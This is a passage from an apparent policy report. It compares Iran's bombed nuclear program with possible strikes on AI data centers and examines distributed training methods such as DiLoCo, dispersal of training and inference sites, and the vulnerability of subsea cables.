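The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had about 9,900 kilograms of enriched uranium when the attacks began, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent. Shafaq News, citing Reuters, reported that the missing stock would be enough for about ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. In solid form, the gas containing those 440.9 kilograms would take up about 130 liters, less than a bathtub, although Iran has to divide it among many containers.

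Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA believed a significant amount of this uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels. In February, the agency had told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic near the entrance. Iran has never told the agency what happened to the uranium. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, according to Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). By mid-November 2026, inspectors had not checked it for 17 months.

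### Inspectors lose access

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. The June 2025 attacks affected nine of them, counting the plant that inspectors have never seen. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in early July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo that September on how to resume inspections, but Iran canceled the agreement in November, on the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information about its uranium.

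Inspectors visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once before the end of February 2026, according to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*. After the second war began, they visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station.

On September 9 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. The Arms Control Association judged in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) that the council was unlikely to act, because Russia and China opposed the move and can veto any resolution. Iran's ambassador said the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that the agency saw no technical obstacle and had long been ready to return.

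Iran had been limiting inspections for years before the attacks that it blames for their breakdown. In February 2021 it stopped applying the agreement that let inspectors visit undeclared places, and it stopped giving early notice of new facilities. The bombing reduced inspectors' patchy access to almost none and gave Iran an argument that Russia and China were willing to support.

### A second war

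On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, partly to keep it from building a bomb. Satellite images soon showed damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz and, in late March, severe damage to a plant at Khondab that makes heavy water, which some reactors need. Iran also reported attacks on the Bushehr site, where a structure about 350 meters from the reactor was damaged.

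After three months of war, the IAEA sent its members a report with no major change to its assessment of Iran's nuclear program, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change Despite War*. This is only weak evidence that the war achieved little, because inspectors could not see what had been damaged.

In June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Dilution would reverse the enrichment by mixing uranium-238 back in. Iran has not yet let anyone verify that it has diluted the uranium, and in November its top security official repeated that the uranium would not leave the country. On December 5 Iran's foreign minister called the memorandum an "available basis" for further talks,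 according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

### Four parallels with AI sites

Burial made Iran's enrichment plants harder to attack but did not prevent an attack. Eight ordinary fighter-bombers could destroy Osirak, while striking Fordow required a bomb and a bomber that only the United States had. Fordow also survived for about 16 years after Iran disclosed it, though diplomacy was part of the reason. That would be long enough for an AI company, whose chips are out of date in about five years, but a company digging today could not count on 16 years of protection because the bombs now exist. Digging deeper might still protect a site, as it may have protected the tunnels at Isfahan.

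Iran's enriched uranium, which can be moved, was much harder to eliminate than its enrichment plants. Model weights would be harder still, because a company can keep copies in ten countries, while each kilogram of uranium is in only one place and can be weighed by inspectors. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares AI chips to enriched uranium because a country needs large quantities of both. In an air attack, however, chips are more like centrifuges, since they are bulky, fragile and installed in halls whose location is known, and the weights are more like the uranium.

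An unfinished model can also survive if its owner has stored its saved progress elsewhere. Suppose a strike destroys the site when a 90-day training run is four-fifths done. The remaining work would take 18 days on the original machines. On a cluster one-tenth as large, it would take 180 days, compared with 900 days to start again. If the model is already finished, the strike achieves even less. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations uses as much computing as about a trillion replies, so a site with 1 percent of the lost computing power could produce ten billion replies in the time the training took.

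Iran's knowledge also survived. Killing scientists removes experience, but Iran has run centrifuges for about twenty years and trained many people to build and repair them. AI knowledge is spread more widely, among thousands of engineers at competing companies and in published papers, so an attacker could destroy one company's cluster without affecting what its rivals know.

Outsiders knew less about Iran's program after the strikes than before. No international agency inspects data centers yet, and an attack on one could easily keep inspections from starting, because a government that has just lost a site would be reluctant to give foreigners a list of the others.

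### Differences that matter

An enrichment plant is far easier to bury than a data center, because it gives off very little heat. Even at a full kilowatt per centrifuge, including lighting and ventilation, Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges would have given off three megawatts. A gigawatt data center has to shed more than 300 times as much. Iran could also run a small plant in a tunnel unnoticed, which is hardly possible with a gigawatt data center.

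Data centers are mostly civilian. Iran said that its enrichment plants were civilian too, but the Security Council had ordered it to stop enriching uranium. No treaty bans training a large model, so an attacker would have a weaker legal excuse for striking a data center than for striking Iran's plants. Even the excuse for striking Iran's plants was poor, because member states of the IAEA had declared that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter.

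A company that loses its chips can buy or rent others abroad, while Iran had to make its own centrifuges under sanctions. An AI project could therefore recover faster than Iran's enrichment program, at least while chips are available. But a delay of the same length does more harm to an AI project, because rivals keep adding computing power.

The biggest difference between these strikes and an attack on AI projects is that Iran, Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons. The United States and China, the countries most likely to threaten each other's AI projects, both have them. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A rival would have far more to lose by attacking China's AI projects today than the United States would have had by attacking its nuclear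 program then.

### Iran as a precedent for MAIM

Three months after the first strikes, Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of the MAIM proposal, and Adam Khoja wrote in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that MAIM is a form of preemption, "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They meant that a state disrupts a dangerous project before it succeeds, rather than relying on retaliation as in nuclear deterrence. The United States attacked Iran again eight months after its first strikes.

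Iran's history is relevant to their critics' objections, although those are about AI. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that even a credible threat might not deter a country, because abandoning a program would leave it about as badly off as losing the program to an attack. Iran faced such threats for two decades and responded in part by building enrichment plants underground. It did accept strict limits in a 2015 agreement, which stopped enrichment at Fordow until 2019, but in return for sanctions relief. The threat seems to have worked best when combined with an offer.

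Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined rival, because protection uses up the rival's resources and reveals its intentions. Fordow fits this description reasonably well. By building there, Iran gave up most of the capacity it could have had at Natanz, and the plant's discovery alarmed other governments and helped them agree on sanctions.

Rehman and colleagues also worried that a state might misjudge its rival's progress and attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race to build superintelligence, regardless of MAIM, and that inspections backed by the threat of sabotage would reduce it. Iran's case partly supports this, because inspectors had their best access under the 2015 agreement, while the threat of attack was in the background. But after Israel and the United States attacked, inspectors lost most of that access,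 and they still did not know where the uranium was when the second war began.

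## Spreading out training and inference

An AI company that can't bury its computers or reliably defend them can still divide them among more sites. This is easy for inference, which companies already run in many places. Training is harder to divide, and companies have mostly kept each run on one campus or a few close together.

### Why training stays in one place

A training run consists of hundreds of thousands of steps or more. In each step the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to change every weight in the model so that it does slightly better, and make the change. A company splits the batch among many groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model. The groups have to combine their proposed changes before any of them can start the next step, or the copies would become different from one another. This means the slowest chip limits the speed of all the others. *Agora* (2026),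 a paper on training with scattered computers, explains that this arrangement assumes a fast network with a fixed layout, identical chips, and hardware that seldom fails.

Training even one copy of a large model takes many chips. According to Wojdyla's *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (2026), a common setup stores 16 bytes per weight during training, because the chips must hold the weights, the proposed changes to them and a record of earlier changes. At this rate, a model with 535 billion weights needs about 8.6 terabytes. The chips in that example hold about 0.2 terabytes each, so one copy fills at least 44 of them. A large run uses thousands of chips, and the more chips take part, the more data they have to exchange every second. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* compares a 2017 model that trained on 8 chips for 12 hours with Meta's Llama 3.1, which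 trained on about 16,000 for two months.

Inference needs much less. A finished model with a trillion 2-byte weights takes up 2 terabytes and fits on 11 of the same chips, plus a few more for working memory. Copies of the model don't have to exchange anything, so one can answer a user in Ohio while another answers a user in Japan. NVIDIA (2026) has described running "frontier-class" models on eight of its small DGX Spark computers, though that setup could serve only a few people at a time.

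### Training apart and averaging the results

Suppose two distant sites train that trillion-weight model together. Each site has to send the other 2 terabytes of changes, or 16 terabits, per exchange. If a step takes 20 seconds and they exchange changes after every step, they need a link of 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8 terabits per second in each direction. If they exchange changes only once every 100 steps, they have 2,000 seconds to send the same amount, so they need only 8 gigabits per second, a speed that businesses can buy from internet providers.

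Low-communication training makes the slower link usable. The best-known version is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It works like this:

1. All the sites start with the same weights.
2. Each site trains on its own share of the data for many steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved since the start.
4. The sites average these movements and apply the result to the shared weights. They also add some of the movement from earlier rounds, which keeps the model heading in a consistent direction.
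5. Every site loads the new weights and starts again.

In the first experiments, *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that training across eight groups of chips worked as well as ordinary training and needed 500 times less communication.

Later versions reduced the traffic further. The original method sends everything at once, so the chips may sit idle while they wait. Newer methods split the model into pieces and send one piece at each step while the chips keep working. Others compress the changes. The volunteers who trained Covenant-72B over the internet sent only one value in every 64, at very low precision, and saved the rest for later rounds. With that compression, each site in the trillion-weight example would need to send only about 110 megabits per second.

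Training this way wastes some computing power, because sites that work alone for a while push the model in slightly different directions, and averaging their results cancels part of their progress. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates, based on tests in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), that going from one group to eight is equivalent to dividing the computing power by 1.5. If that trend continues, a run spread over 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing power as a single group to produce the same model.

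### The largest runs across distant sites

The table lists the main runs for which developers have published details. The figures for the three internet runs come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026).

| Run | Weights | Where it ran | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 machines on the internet | Computed 82% of the time; scored below an ordinary 7-billion model on all seven tests |
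| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | Machines on the internet | Also below the 7-billion model on all seven tests |
| Nemotron-4 (2025) | 340 billion | Two data centers 1,000 km apart | More than 96% of the speed of a single site |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 groups on the internet, each receiving at 500 megabits per second and sending at 110 | Computed 94.5% of the time; close to ordinary models of its size |
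| Google DeepMind test (2026) | 12 billion | Four US regions, links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second | More than 20 times faster than the usual method of synchronizing |

Covenant-72B is the most encouraging of the training runs over the internet. It scored higher than Meta's LLaMA-2-70B on two of seven tests and lower on the other five, by up to 5.4 percentage points. LLaMA-2-70B was trained on almost twice as much text, but it dates from 2023. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is loose because the two models were trained with different data and methods.

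These runs were also small. Twenty groups of eight chips are 160 chips, a little more than two racks. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ calculations, by the usual rule of six per weight for every word or piece of a word it read. That is about a thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates xAI used for Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. The method's efficiency on 160 chips is only modest evidence of how efficient it would be on a million.

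NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 test is closer to what a large company would do. It used 3,072 chips, half at each of two sites. The sites apparently exchanged their changes to the model at every step, so the distance should not have affected the model's quality. This requires a very fast link, but a company that has spent $38 billion on a campus can afford one.

Google DeepMind designed its Decoupled DiLoCo method to cope with failures as well as slow links. Each group sends its changes to a central program without waiting for the others. The program merges whatever has arrived and sends back updated weights. If one of eight groups disappears, the other seven continue. When the missing group returns, it copies the current weights from another group and rejoins.

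*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates training on 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds across the cluster. With ordinary training, even using software that drops broken chips and carries on, the cluster did useful work 58 percent of the time. Splitting the chips into eight separate groups raised this to 88 percent, and sixteen groups raised it to 93 percent. The paper's real experiments used only thousands of chips. The simulated failures were also random, whereas an enemy could hit several sites in the same hour. The central program runs on ordinary processors, though, so an owner could cheaply keep spare copies of it in several places.

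*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that models trained by the new method averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for ordinary training. This small difference is consistent with the estimate that eight groups waste a third of the computing power. Losing that much lowers benchmark scores only slightly, and scores in these tests varied by almost a point between runs.

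### Linking campuses for more power

The biggest companies have probably already gone further than the published experiments. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a model that one company trained at many sites. Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centers, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, although nobody outside the company knows how many or how far apart they were. The same article quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. Microsoft has described a network for its cloud business, Azure, for training "across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions".

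Suppliers expect more training to be spread across clusters. Lockwood reports in *multicluster training* that Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, calls this "scale-across". Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join clusters in different regions.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines whether a very large training run could be spread over much of the eastern United States. Its scenario has 10 gigawatts of computing at 23 sites, joined in a ring by 4,800 kilometers of fiber, training a model with 72 trillion weights and synchronizing after every step. A signal would take only 24 milliseconds to travel the ring, a tiny fraction of the roughly five seconds each step lasts. The hard part is the volume of data, because each link would have to carry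 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

The network would cost only about $410 million, compared with $90 billion to build the data centers and $150 billion for the racks of chips. Training would take at most 5 percent longer. A company that can pay for dedicated fiber can therefore avoid the losses of low-communication training.

Epoch AI still expected companies to prefer single campuses while they could get enough power for them. Extra links add points of failure, software for many sites is harder to write, and permits for fiber that crosses several states are complicated to get. A new training method might also need faster communication than a scattered cluster can provide. Companies would spread out mainly because utilities are reluctant to supply several gigawatts in one place. The largest campuses have since passed one gigawatt, and the interest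 in scale-across networks suggests that limits on power supply are now pushing some companies to spread out.

Linking campuses to get more electricity does not by itself make a training run safer. Suppose a company needs three campuses for one run, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of a long outage before the run ends. If losing any campus stops the run, the risk rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent. Spreading the run protects it only if it can continue on two campuses, as with Decoupled DiLoCo, or quickly restart from saved progress on a smaller scale.

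Volunteers on the internet are much less likely to provide a reserve of computing power. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing power of the leading runs. That computing power was growing about 20-fold a year for internet runs and about fivefold for the leading ones, so the gap could close in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubted they would, because the volunteers would need billions of dollars' worth of chips.

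### Losing training and keeping the running models

A country or company that disperses its inference could probably keep using its existing models even if it lost the ability to train new ones. Copies of the weights would survive, any group of about a dozen chips can run them, and destroying one site removes only that site's share of the capacity.

An army could probably spread out the inference it urgently needs. At Ostrovsky's rough figure of 100 trillion calculations per reply, a million replies an hour take about 28 quadrillion calculations per second. A 72-chip rack can do 360 quadrillion at its peak, so one rack would be enough even at a tenth of that speed. Racks cost about $3 million each, so an army could put one in each of 20 places for $60 million. If its requests set off long tasks that each need a thousand times as much computing, it would need nearly 800 racks, which use around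 100 megawatts. That is a tenth of what a gigawatt campus uses, and the racks would still be easy to divide among sites.

The asymmetry is weaker for a whole company or economy, because the best models are often trained and run for the public on the same campuses. New generations of hardware do not arrive everywhere at once, as Douillard points out, and the newest sites tend to get them first. AI computing is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest site had less than 2 percent of the world's total, and a rough calculation from its newer data gives nearly 4 percent.

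Suppose a developer has a one-gigawatt campus and ten 100-megawatt sites, and uses 60 percent of the total power to serve users and the rest for research and training. If it loses the campus, it can keep running its models at the other sites, but it has only one gigawatt left, and serving its users took 1.2. It could stop all research and training and serve 83 percent of the old demand, or keep some research going and turn more users away. It could also move users to a smaller model that needs fewer chips.

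The split of computing between training and inference is uncertain, and Brookings collects three recent judgments that differ. The International Energy Agency wrote in 2026 that AI's energy use had "shifted decisively from training to inference". McKinsey projected in December 2025 that inference would not overtake training until 2027. The Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI thought in August 2025 that the trend was unclear, since strong demand for AI might also encourage companies to train bigger models. These judgments may differ partly because of what is counted. For example, when a company runs a model a million times to test a research idea, the computing could be counted as either inference or development.

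Inference used for research affects how fast AI improves. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily after the first stage of training, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which is inference. AI systems that run experiments or write code for a laboratory also use inference. A strike that destroyed most of a country's inference capacity would therefore slow its AI progress as well as its apps. Brookings treats sites that run inference for research as just as sensitive as training sites.

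This objection is right about what is at stake, but it doesn't make AI progress easier to stop, because reinforcement learning is easier to disperse than the first stage of training. The machines that generate attempts don't need to keep in step and can use a version of the model that is two to five updates old. With an 8-gigabit-per-second link, a distant site could download the updated trillion-weight model every 33 minutes. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, improved a 32-billion-weight model this way with more than 800 scattered machines. The machines generating attempts used four times as much computing as the ones doing the training, according to Epoch AI. In a project with that ratio, only a fifth of the computing needs fast links.

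An attacker who destroyed only the largest training clusters would delay the next big model but leave the victim able to improve the ones it had. To stop those improvements, the attacker would also have to hit inference sites, and there are many more of them. The victim would also be more likely to treat strikes on those sites as an attack on its whole economy.

### Counting sites, as with bombers

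Wohlstetter judged dispersal by comparing what an extra base cost the defender with what an extra missile cost the attacker. To do this for a training cluster, one needs to know how much of the cluster still works after an attack. Suppose its owner divides it equally among *n* sites that use low-communication training, and *m* of them survive. If each eightfold increase in the number of sites wastes computing at the same rate as the first, the share of the original training power that remains is

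(*m* ÷ *n*) ÷ 1.5^(log₈ *m*)

The table gives the results, with inference in the last column for comparison. Spreading out inference wastes nothing, so the remaining share is *m* ÷ *n*.

| Number of sites | Training power before an attack | Training power after losing one site | Training power after losing three | Inference after losing three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 87% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
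| 4 | 76% | 61% | 25% | 25% |
| 8 | 67% | 60% | 46% | 63% |
| 23 | 54% | 52% | 48% | 87% |

If an attacker can destroy only one site, four training sites are as good as eight and better than 23. Spreading training over dozens of sites makes sense only if the owner fears losing many of them. For inference, more sites are always better, apart from their cost.

The second column shows the output lost in peacetime, which for eight sites is a third of the cluster's output every day. Accepting that loss would make sense only if an attack were quite likely. But the owner can avoid most of it by joining the sites with fast fiber, synchronizing at every step in normal times, and switching to low-communication training if a site or a link is lost. The owner would have to write and test the software for both methods before a crisis.

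The sites also cost more to build, because each needs its own substation, guards and permits. If dividing a gigawatt campus into eight adds 10 percent to the $12 billion bill for land, buildings and utilities, the increase is $1.2 billion, or about $170 million for each of the seven extra sites. Fiber adds about $18 million at the price in the 23-site example. An attacker who sends 100 drones at $30,000 each spends $3 million on each extra site, so dispersal fails Wohlstetter's test for data centers, as it did for the bombers.

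The test assumes that the attacker can reach every site, which a superpower can. For a weaker enemy, getting the weapons to the target may be harder than buying them. Suppose saboteurs inside the country have to prepare a separate attack on each of the eight sites, police have a 20 percent chance of discovering each team beforehand, and one discovery puts all the sites on alert. The chance that every team stays hidden is about 17 percent, compared with 80 percent for an attack on a single campus. Dispersal also protects against fires, storms and local power failures, which are much more common than wars.

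Dispersal makes active defense more expensive. One Patriot battery costs little compared with a gigawatt campus, but splitting the campus into eight sites and giving each its own battery would add more than 20 percent to the price. An owner may have to choose between a few well-defended sites and many that have only fences, nets and jammers. Against drones, many lightly protected sites are probably the better choice.

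A bomber force also needed only enough survivors to retaliate, and a small fraction might be enough. Similarly, a few hundred racks may be enough for the most urgent military inference. Training has no such threshold, and a cluster that keeps 60 percent of its power takes about 1.7 times as long to finish the same run. That delay matters if a rival is close behind.

Dispersed bombers could take off without hearing from one another, provided the order to attack reached each base. Dispersed inference sites are almost as independent, as long as users can reach them. Sites that train a model together have to keep exchanging their changes to it, even if only every half hour or so. If the links between them fail for days, the owner has several small clusters that are each training a different model.

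## Subsea cables and network links between dispersed sites

Dividing AI computing among many sites protects it only while the sites can reach their users and, for some kinds of work, one another. An owner who spreads out has fewer huge buildings to defend but depends on thousands of kilometers of cable that nobody can guard along its whole length. Amazon customers were able to copy their data out of the Gulf in March 2026 only because the cables still worked.

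### How the network fits together

Data leave a data center as pulses of light in optical fiber. On land, the fiber leads to exchange points, buildings where companies' networks connect and exchange traffic. At the coast, it reaches a landing station, where a subsea cable comes ashore. *Thwarting Communications Blackout* (Stokes and Claffey, 2026) describes a subsea cable as roughly the width of a garden hose, mostly armor and insulation around hair-thin strands of glass. About 600 of these cables lie on the seabed.

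People often say that subsea cables carry 99 percent of intercontinental data. Mauldin (2023), of the telecoms research firm TeleGeography, traced the claim in *Do Submarine Cables Account For Over 99% of Intercontinental Data Traffic?* to old American figures, in which satellites had 0.37 percent of the country's international capacity. Mauldin thinks the claim is true but says nobody has the satellite data to calculate the exact share.

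Cloud, social media and AI companies accounted for 75 percent of the international capacity in use in 2025, according to *Connecting the AI Revolution* (Mauldin, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are building private networks to connect their data centers, and Google already moves computing work to whichever of its sites have spare power and chips.

Cables bunch together where the sea is narrow or where many countries want to connect. Capacity's *Iran-US war puts subsea cable network on a knife-edge* (2026) reports 17 cables in the Red Sea. The law firm Steptoe estimates that about 90 percent of communications between Europe and Asia pass through the Bab el-Mandeb strait at its southern end. The Strait of Hormuz is another bottleneck. Singapore, with 25 cable landings, is the most connected hub in Asia.

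### Accidents and sabotage

Fishing and anchors cause more than 80 percent of the 150 to 200 subsea cable faults that occur worldwide each year, according to ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies. The cable industry's protection committee estimates that about 1 percent of faults are intentional, or roughly two a year. RAND's *Deterring Russia Beneath the Waves* (2026) counts 44 incidents from January 2024 to July 2025. At the usual rate, there would have been well over 200 faults in that time, so most probably never make the news.

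The table lists the best-known recent cases.

| When and where | What broke | Cause, as far as anyone has established |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023, Taiwan's Matsu Islands | Both cables to the main island, for over 50 days | Two Chinese ships; Taiwan suspects sabotage, China says coincidence |
| October 2023, Baltic Sea | A gas pipeline and data cables | A Chinese ship; intent unresolved |
| February 2024, Red Sea | Three cables, for about six months | The anchor of a ship that Yemen's Houthi rebels had hit |
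| November 2024, Baltic Sea | Two cables, Finland–Germany and Sweden–Lithuania | A Chinese ship is the suspect; intent unresolved |
| January 2025, near Taiwan | One trans-Pacific cable, for two weeks | Taiwan blames a Chinese-owned ship; the owner denies it |
| February 2025, Taiwan's Penghu Islands | One cable | The anchor of a Chinese-owned ship; a court jailed the captain |
| September 2025, Red Sea | Four cables, three of them for five months | Probably an anchor; intent unclear |

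Only the Penghu case comes close to proven sabotage. Taiwan sentenced the ship's captain to three years in prison, while Chinese police claimed that two Taiwanese smugglers had been running the ship. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs says the courts have also convicted people over damage a Chinese fishing boat did to a Matsu cable. Stokes and Claffey count 28 human-caused cable incidents around Taiwan from 2022 to 2025, and class three as suspected or confirmed sabotage.

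The evidence from the Baltic is weaker. Hsu (2026), a former Taiwanese legislator, told an American congressional commission that Russian intelligence had instructed the ship's captain in the November 2024 case. But a Swedish inquiry found no conclusive evidence that the cables had been cut on purpose, according to the BBC's *Taiwan jails China captain for undersea cable sabotage in landmark case*. Opderbeck (2026), in *Untwisting the Security of Undersea Internet Cables*, treats intent as an open question in the Baltic, around Taiwan and in the Red Sea.

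Hsu also argues that Matsu could not have lost two cables in six days by coincidence, but he reports that the Matsu cables broke 12 times in 2023. Twelve breaks scattered at random over a year would produce about two pairs no more than six days apart. Some of the 12 may also have been sabotage, so the timing is weak evidence for either coincidence or sabotage.

The Red Sea breaks did the most damage. In 2024 they disrupted an estimated 25 percent of data traffic between Europe and Asia, an ITU official said in Global Issues' *Invisible highways* (2026). A ship that the Houthis had fired on drifted for two weeks, dragging its anchor, before it sank. Opderbeck thinks it unlikely that they fired on it to cut cables. Fortune (2025) reported that the breaks in September 2025 slowed the internet in parts of Asia and the Gulf, and that the Houthis denied involvement.

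During the 2026 war, Iran publicly described the Hormuz cables as a vulnerable point and said it would charge fees for them. In June, Steptoe still described damage there as a risk, mostly from stray mines and skirmishes. *Navigating Hostile Waters* (Mauldin 2026) notes that the Europe–Asia cables run through the Red Sea and come no closer to Hormuz than about 900 miles. The shipping data firm Windward therefore seems to have been wrong when it warned that the Gulf held the main remaining data link between Europe and Asia. Gulf states also have land connections to their neighbors, though these may not be able to carry all the traffic.

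Russia is at least preparing to attack cables. In the spring of 2026, Britain, Norway and the United States interrupted a Russian exercise near Svalbard, in the Arctic, that simulated disabling subsea cables, according to MarineLink's *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026).

### Repair ships, permits and war

To mend a cable, a ship has to find the break, lift the damaged section, splice in a new length and lower it again. ITU's *Report of the Working Groups* (2026) gives typical times for each stage, which add up to between one and three weeks. The wait before work starts is longer, and its average rose from less than 20 days in 2012 to more than 50 in 2024, although the number of ships and repairs hardly changed. The report attributes the delay partly to permits and customs, since a ship may need approval from several authorities before starting.

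About 22 ships in the world can repair subsea cables, according to *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026). With 200 faults a year, each ship handles about nine, which is manageable because accidents are spread out over time. If 66 cables broke in one week and each repair took three weeks, the last repair would finish after nine weeks, even if every ship were free and nearby. Ships are seldom nearby. Africa's only permanent repair ship is in Cape Town and needs more than ten days to reach the north of the continent.

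War makes the wait for repairs much longer. A ship must hold still for 24 hours or more to make each joint, which makes it an easy target. In 2024 the Houthi threat kept repair crews away from the Red Sea cables for five months, according to TeleGeography's *The State of the Network* (2026), and rival authorities in Yemen complicated the permits. Two weeks into the 2026 war, only one of the Gulf repair company's five ships was inside the Gulf. In May, Windward said the French company Alcatel Submarine Networks had paused repairs in the region, but Alcatel had not confirmed this when The National (2026) asked. Unexploded debris and mines could slow the work even after the fighting ends, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Stuck in Hostile Waters*.

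An opponent may also control the repair crews. One of the three repair operators that cover much of the Pacific is a Shanghai company whose majority owner is owned by the Chinese state. Nikolich and Gallo point out that in a war over Taiwan, Beijing could decline to send its ships. The US Navy retired its own cable ship in 2025. Nikolich and Gallo want Washington to pay for a larger repair fleet and to appoint an authority that decides which cables are repaired first.

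### How much satellites can carry

International internet connections had a total capacity of 2,259 terabits per second in 2026, according to *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps* (Brodsky, 2026). The capacity in use, including technology companies' private networks, had already passed 6,400 terabits per second by the end of 2024.

Starlink, the largest satellite network, said in mid-2025 that it had launched about 450 terabits per second of capacity on more than 7,800 satellites, an average of about 58 gigabits per second each. Most of those satellites are over other parts of the world at any moment. If 20 of them served Taiwan at once, they would supply about 1.2 terabits per second, while one large modern cable can carry around 200.

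The capacity gap between satellites and cables is narrowing. Converge Digest's *Starlink V3 Boosts Per-Satellite Downlink Capacity to 1 Tbps* (2026) describes a new satellite that can send 1 terabit per second to the ground and receive 160 gigabits per second. Twenty of these satellites would provide about a tenth of one cable's capacity to the ground and less than a fiftieth in the other direction. Satellites can therefore replace cables for selected users, but not for a modern economy as a whole.

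### What a cut does to AI work

People who use a model hosted in another country notice a cable cut immediately if their provider has no other route. Text needs very little capacity, though. A thousand-word answer is about 6,000 characters, or 48 kilobits. Allowing ten times that for everything sent with it, a million answers an hour would need about 130 megabits per second, which a handful of satellite connections could carry. Video needs far more, and so do AI agents that move large files.

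AI traffic has to share backup links with all other traffic. In 2023, Matsu's 14,000 residents had a backup microwave link of 2.2 gigabits per second, about a quarter of what they normally used, and the internet was slow for everyone. Unless a government or network operator gives urgent traffic priority, civilian use such as video streaming may delay an army's queries to an AI model. Taiwan has since approved expanding the Matsu link to about 12 gigabits per second, enough to meet peak demand.

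A training run at a single site continues after a network cable to the site is cut, because the chips exchange data over the site's own network and the training text is usually stored there. Remote staff could lose access, so the owner needs people on site who can keep the run going.

If one link breaks in Epoch AI's ring of 23 sites, all the sites stay connected but exchange data at roughly half the speed, so the communication delay might grow from 5 percent to 10 percent. A second break would split the ring in two. The owner could then switch to low-communication training, which in its most compressed form needs 110 megabits per second for a trillion-weight model. A microwave link or a few satellite terminals could supply that.

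### Taiwan

Fifteen cables connect Taiwan to the rest of the world. Having several cables protects very well against accidents. If the world's 600 cables have 200 faults a year, each cable breaks once every three years on average. If each break lasts 60 days, a place with 15 cables has at least one out of action 57 percent of the time. Most users never notice because their traffic takes another route.

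The sum assumes that cables fail independently. In December 2006, an earthquake off Taiwan set off underwater landslides that cut eight of the island's eleven cables. Repairs took 49 days, according to Rough. A Chinese blockade could deliberately cause the same damage and keep repair ships away.

Stokes and Claffey note that China would have to cut every cable to isolate Taiwan completely. They think it might prefer to leave some intact to use for cyberattacks and disinformation. Chinese companies also own all or part of nine of the 12 cable systems that Stokes and Claffey map. These reasons for restraint would probably matter less in an invasion than in a campaign of pressure.

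The more Taiwan's AI users rely on models hosted abroad, the more losing the cables would hurt them. 9DASHLINE's *Ukraine’s real lesson for Taiwan’s communications resilience* warns that services hosted off the island may become unreachable, leaving Taiwan with whatever its domestic network can provide. A model stored in Taiwan would keep working if the data center had power. A good satellite link would be fast enough to bring in new weights, but political and regulatory obstacles keep Taiwan from relying on Starlink, and the alternatives are still small.

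### Singapore and Johor

Singapore is a hub for subsea cables but has little space or spare electricity, so American, Chinese and other companies are building data centers next door in Johor, Malaysia. Many users of those data centers are in other countries, and the natural route to reach those users is through Singapore's cables. This puts a national border between the data centers and the cables.

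The Modern War Institute article describes a Chinese attack on Malaysia as hard to imagine. It suggests that China might press Malaysia to deny American companies access to the data centers, or try to restrict the flow of data to Singapore, which supports the US military's logistics. Repair ships and spare cables would not help against a government order of this kind, because it would cause no physical damage. Companies would have to move the work to another country.

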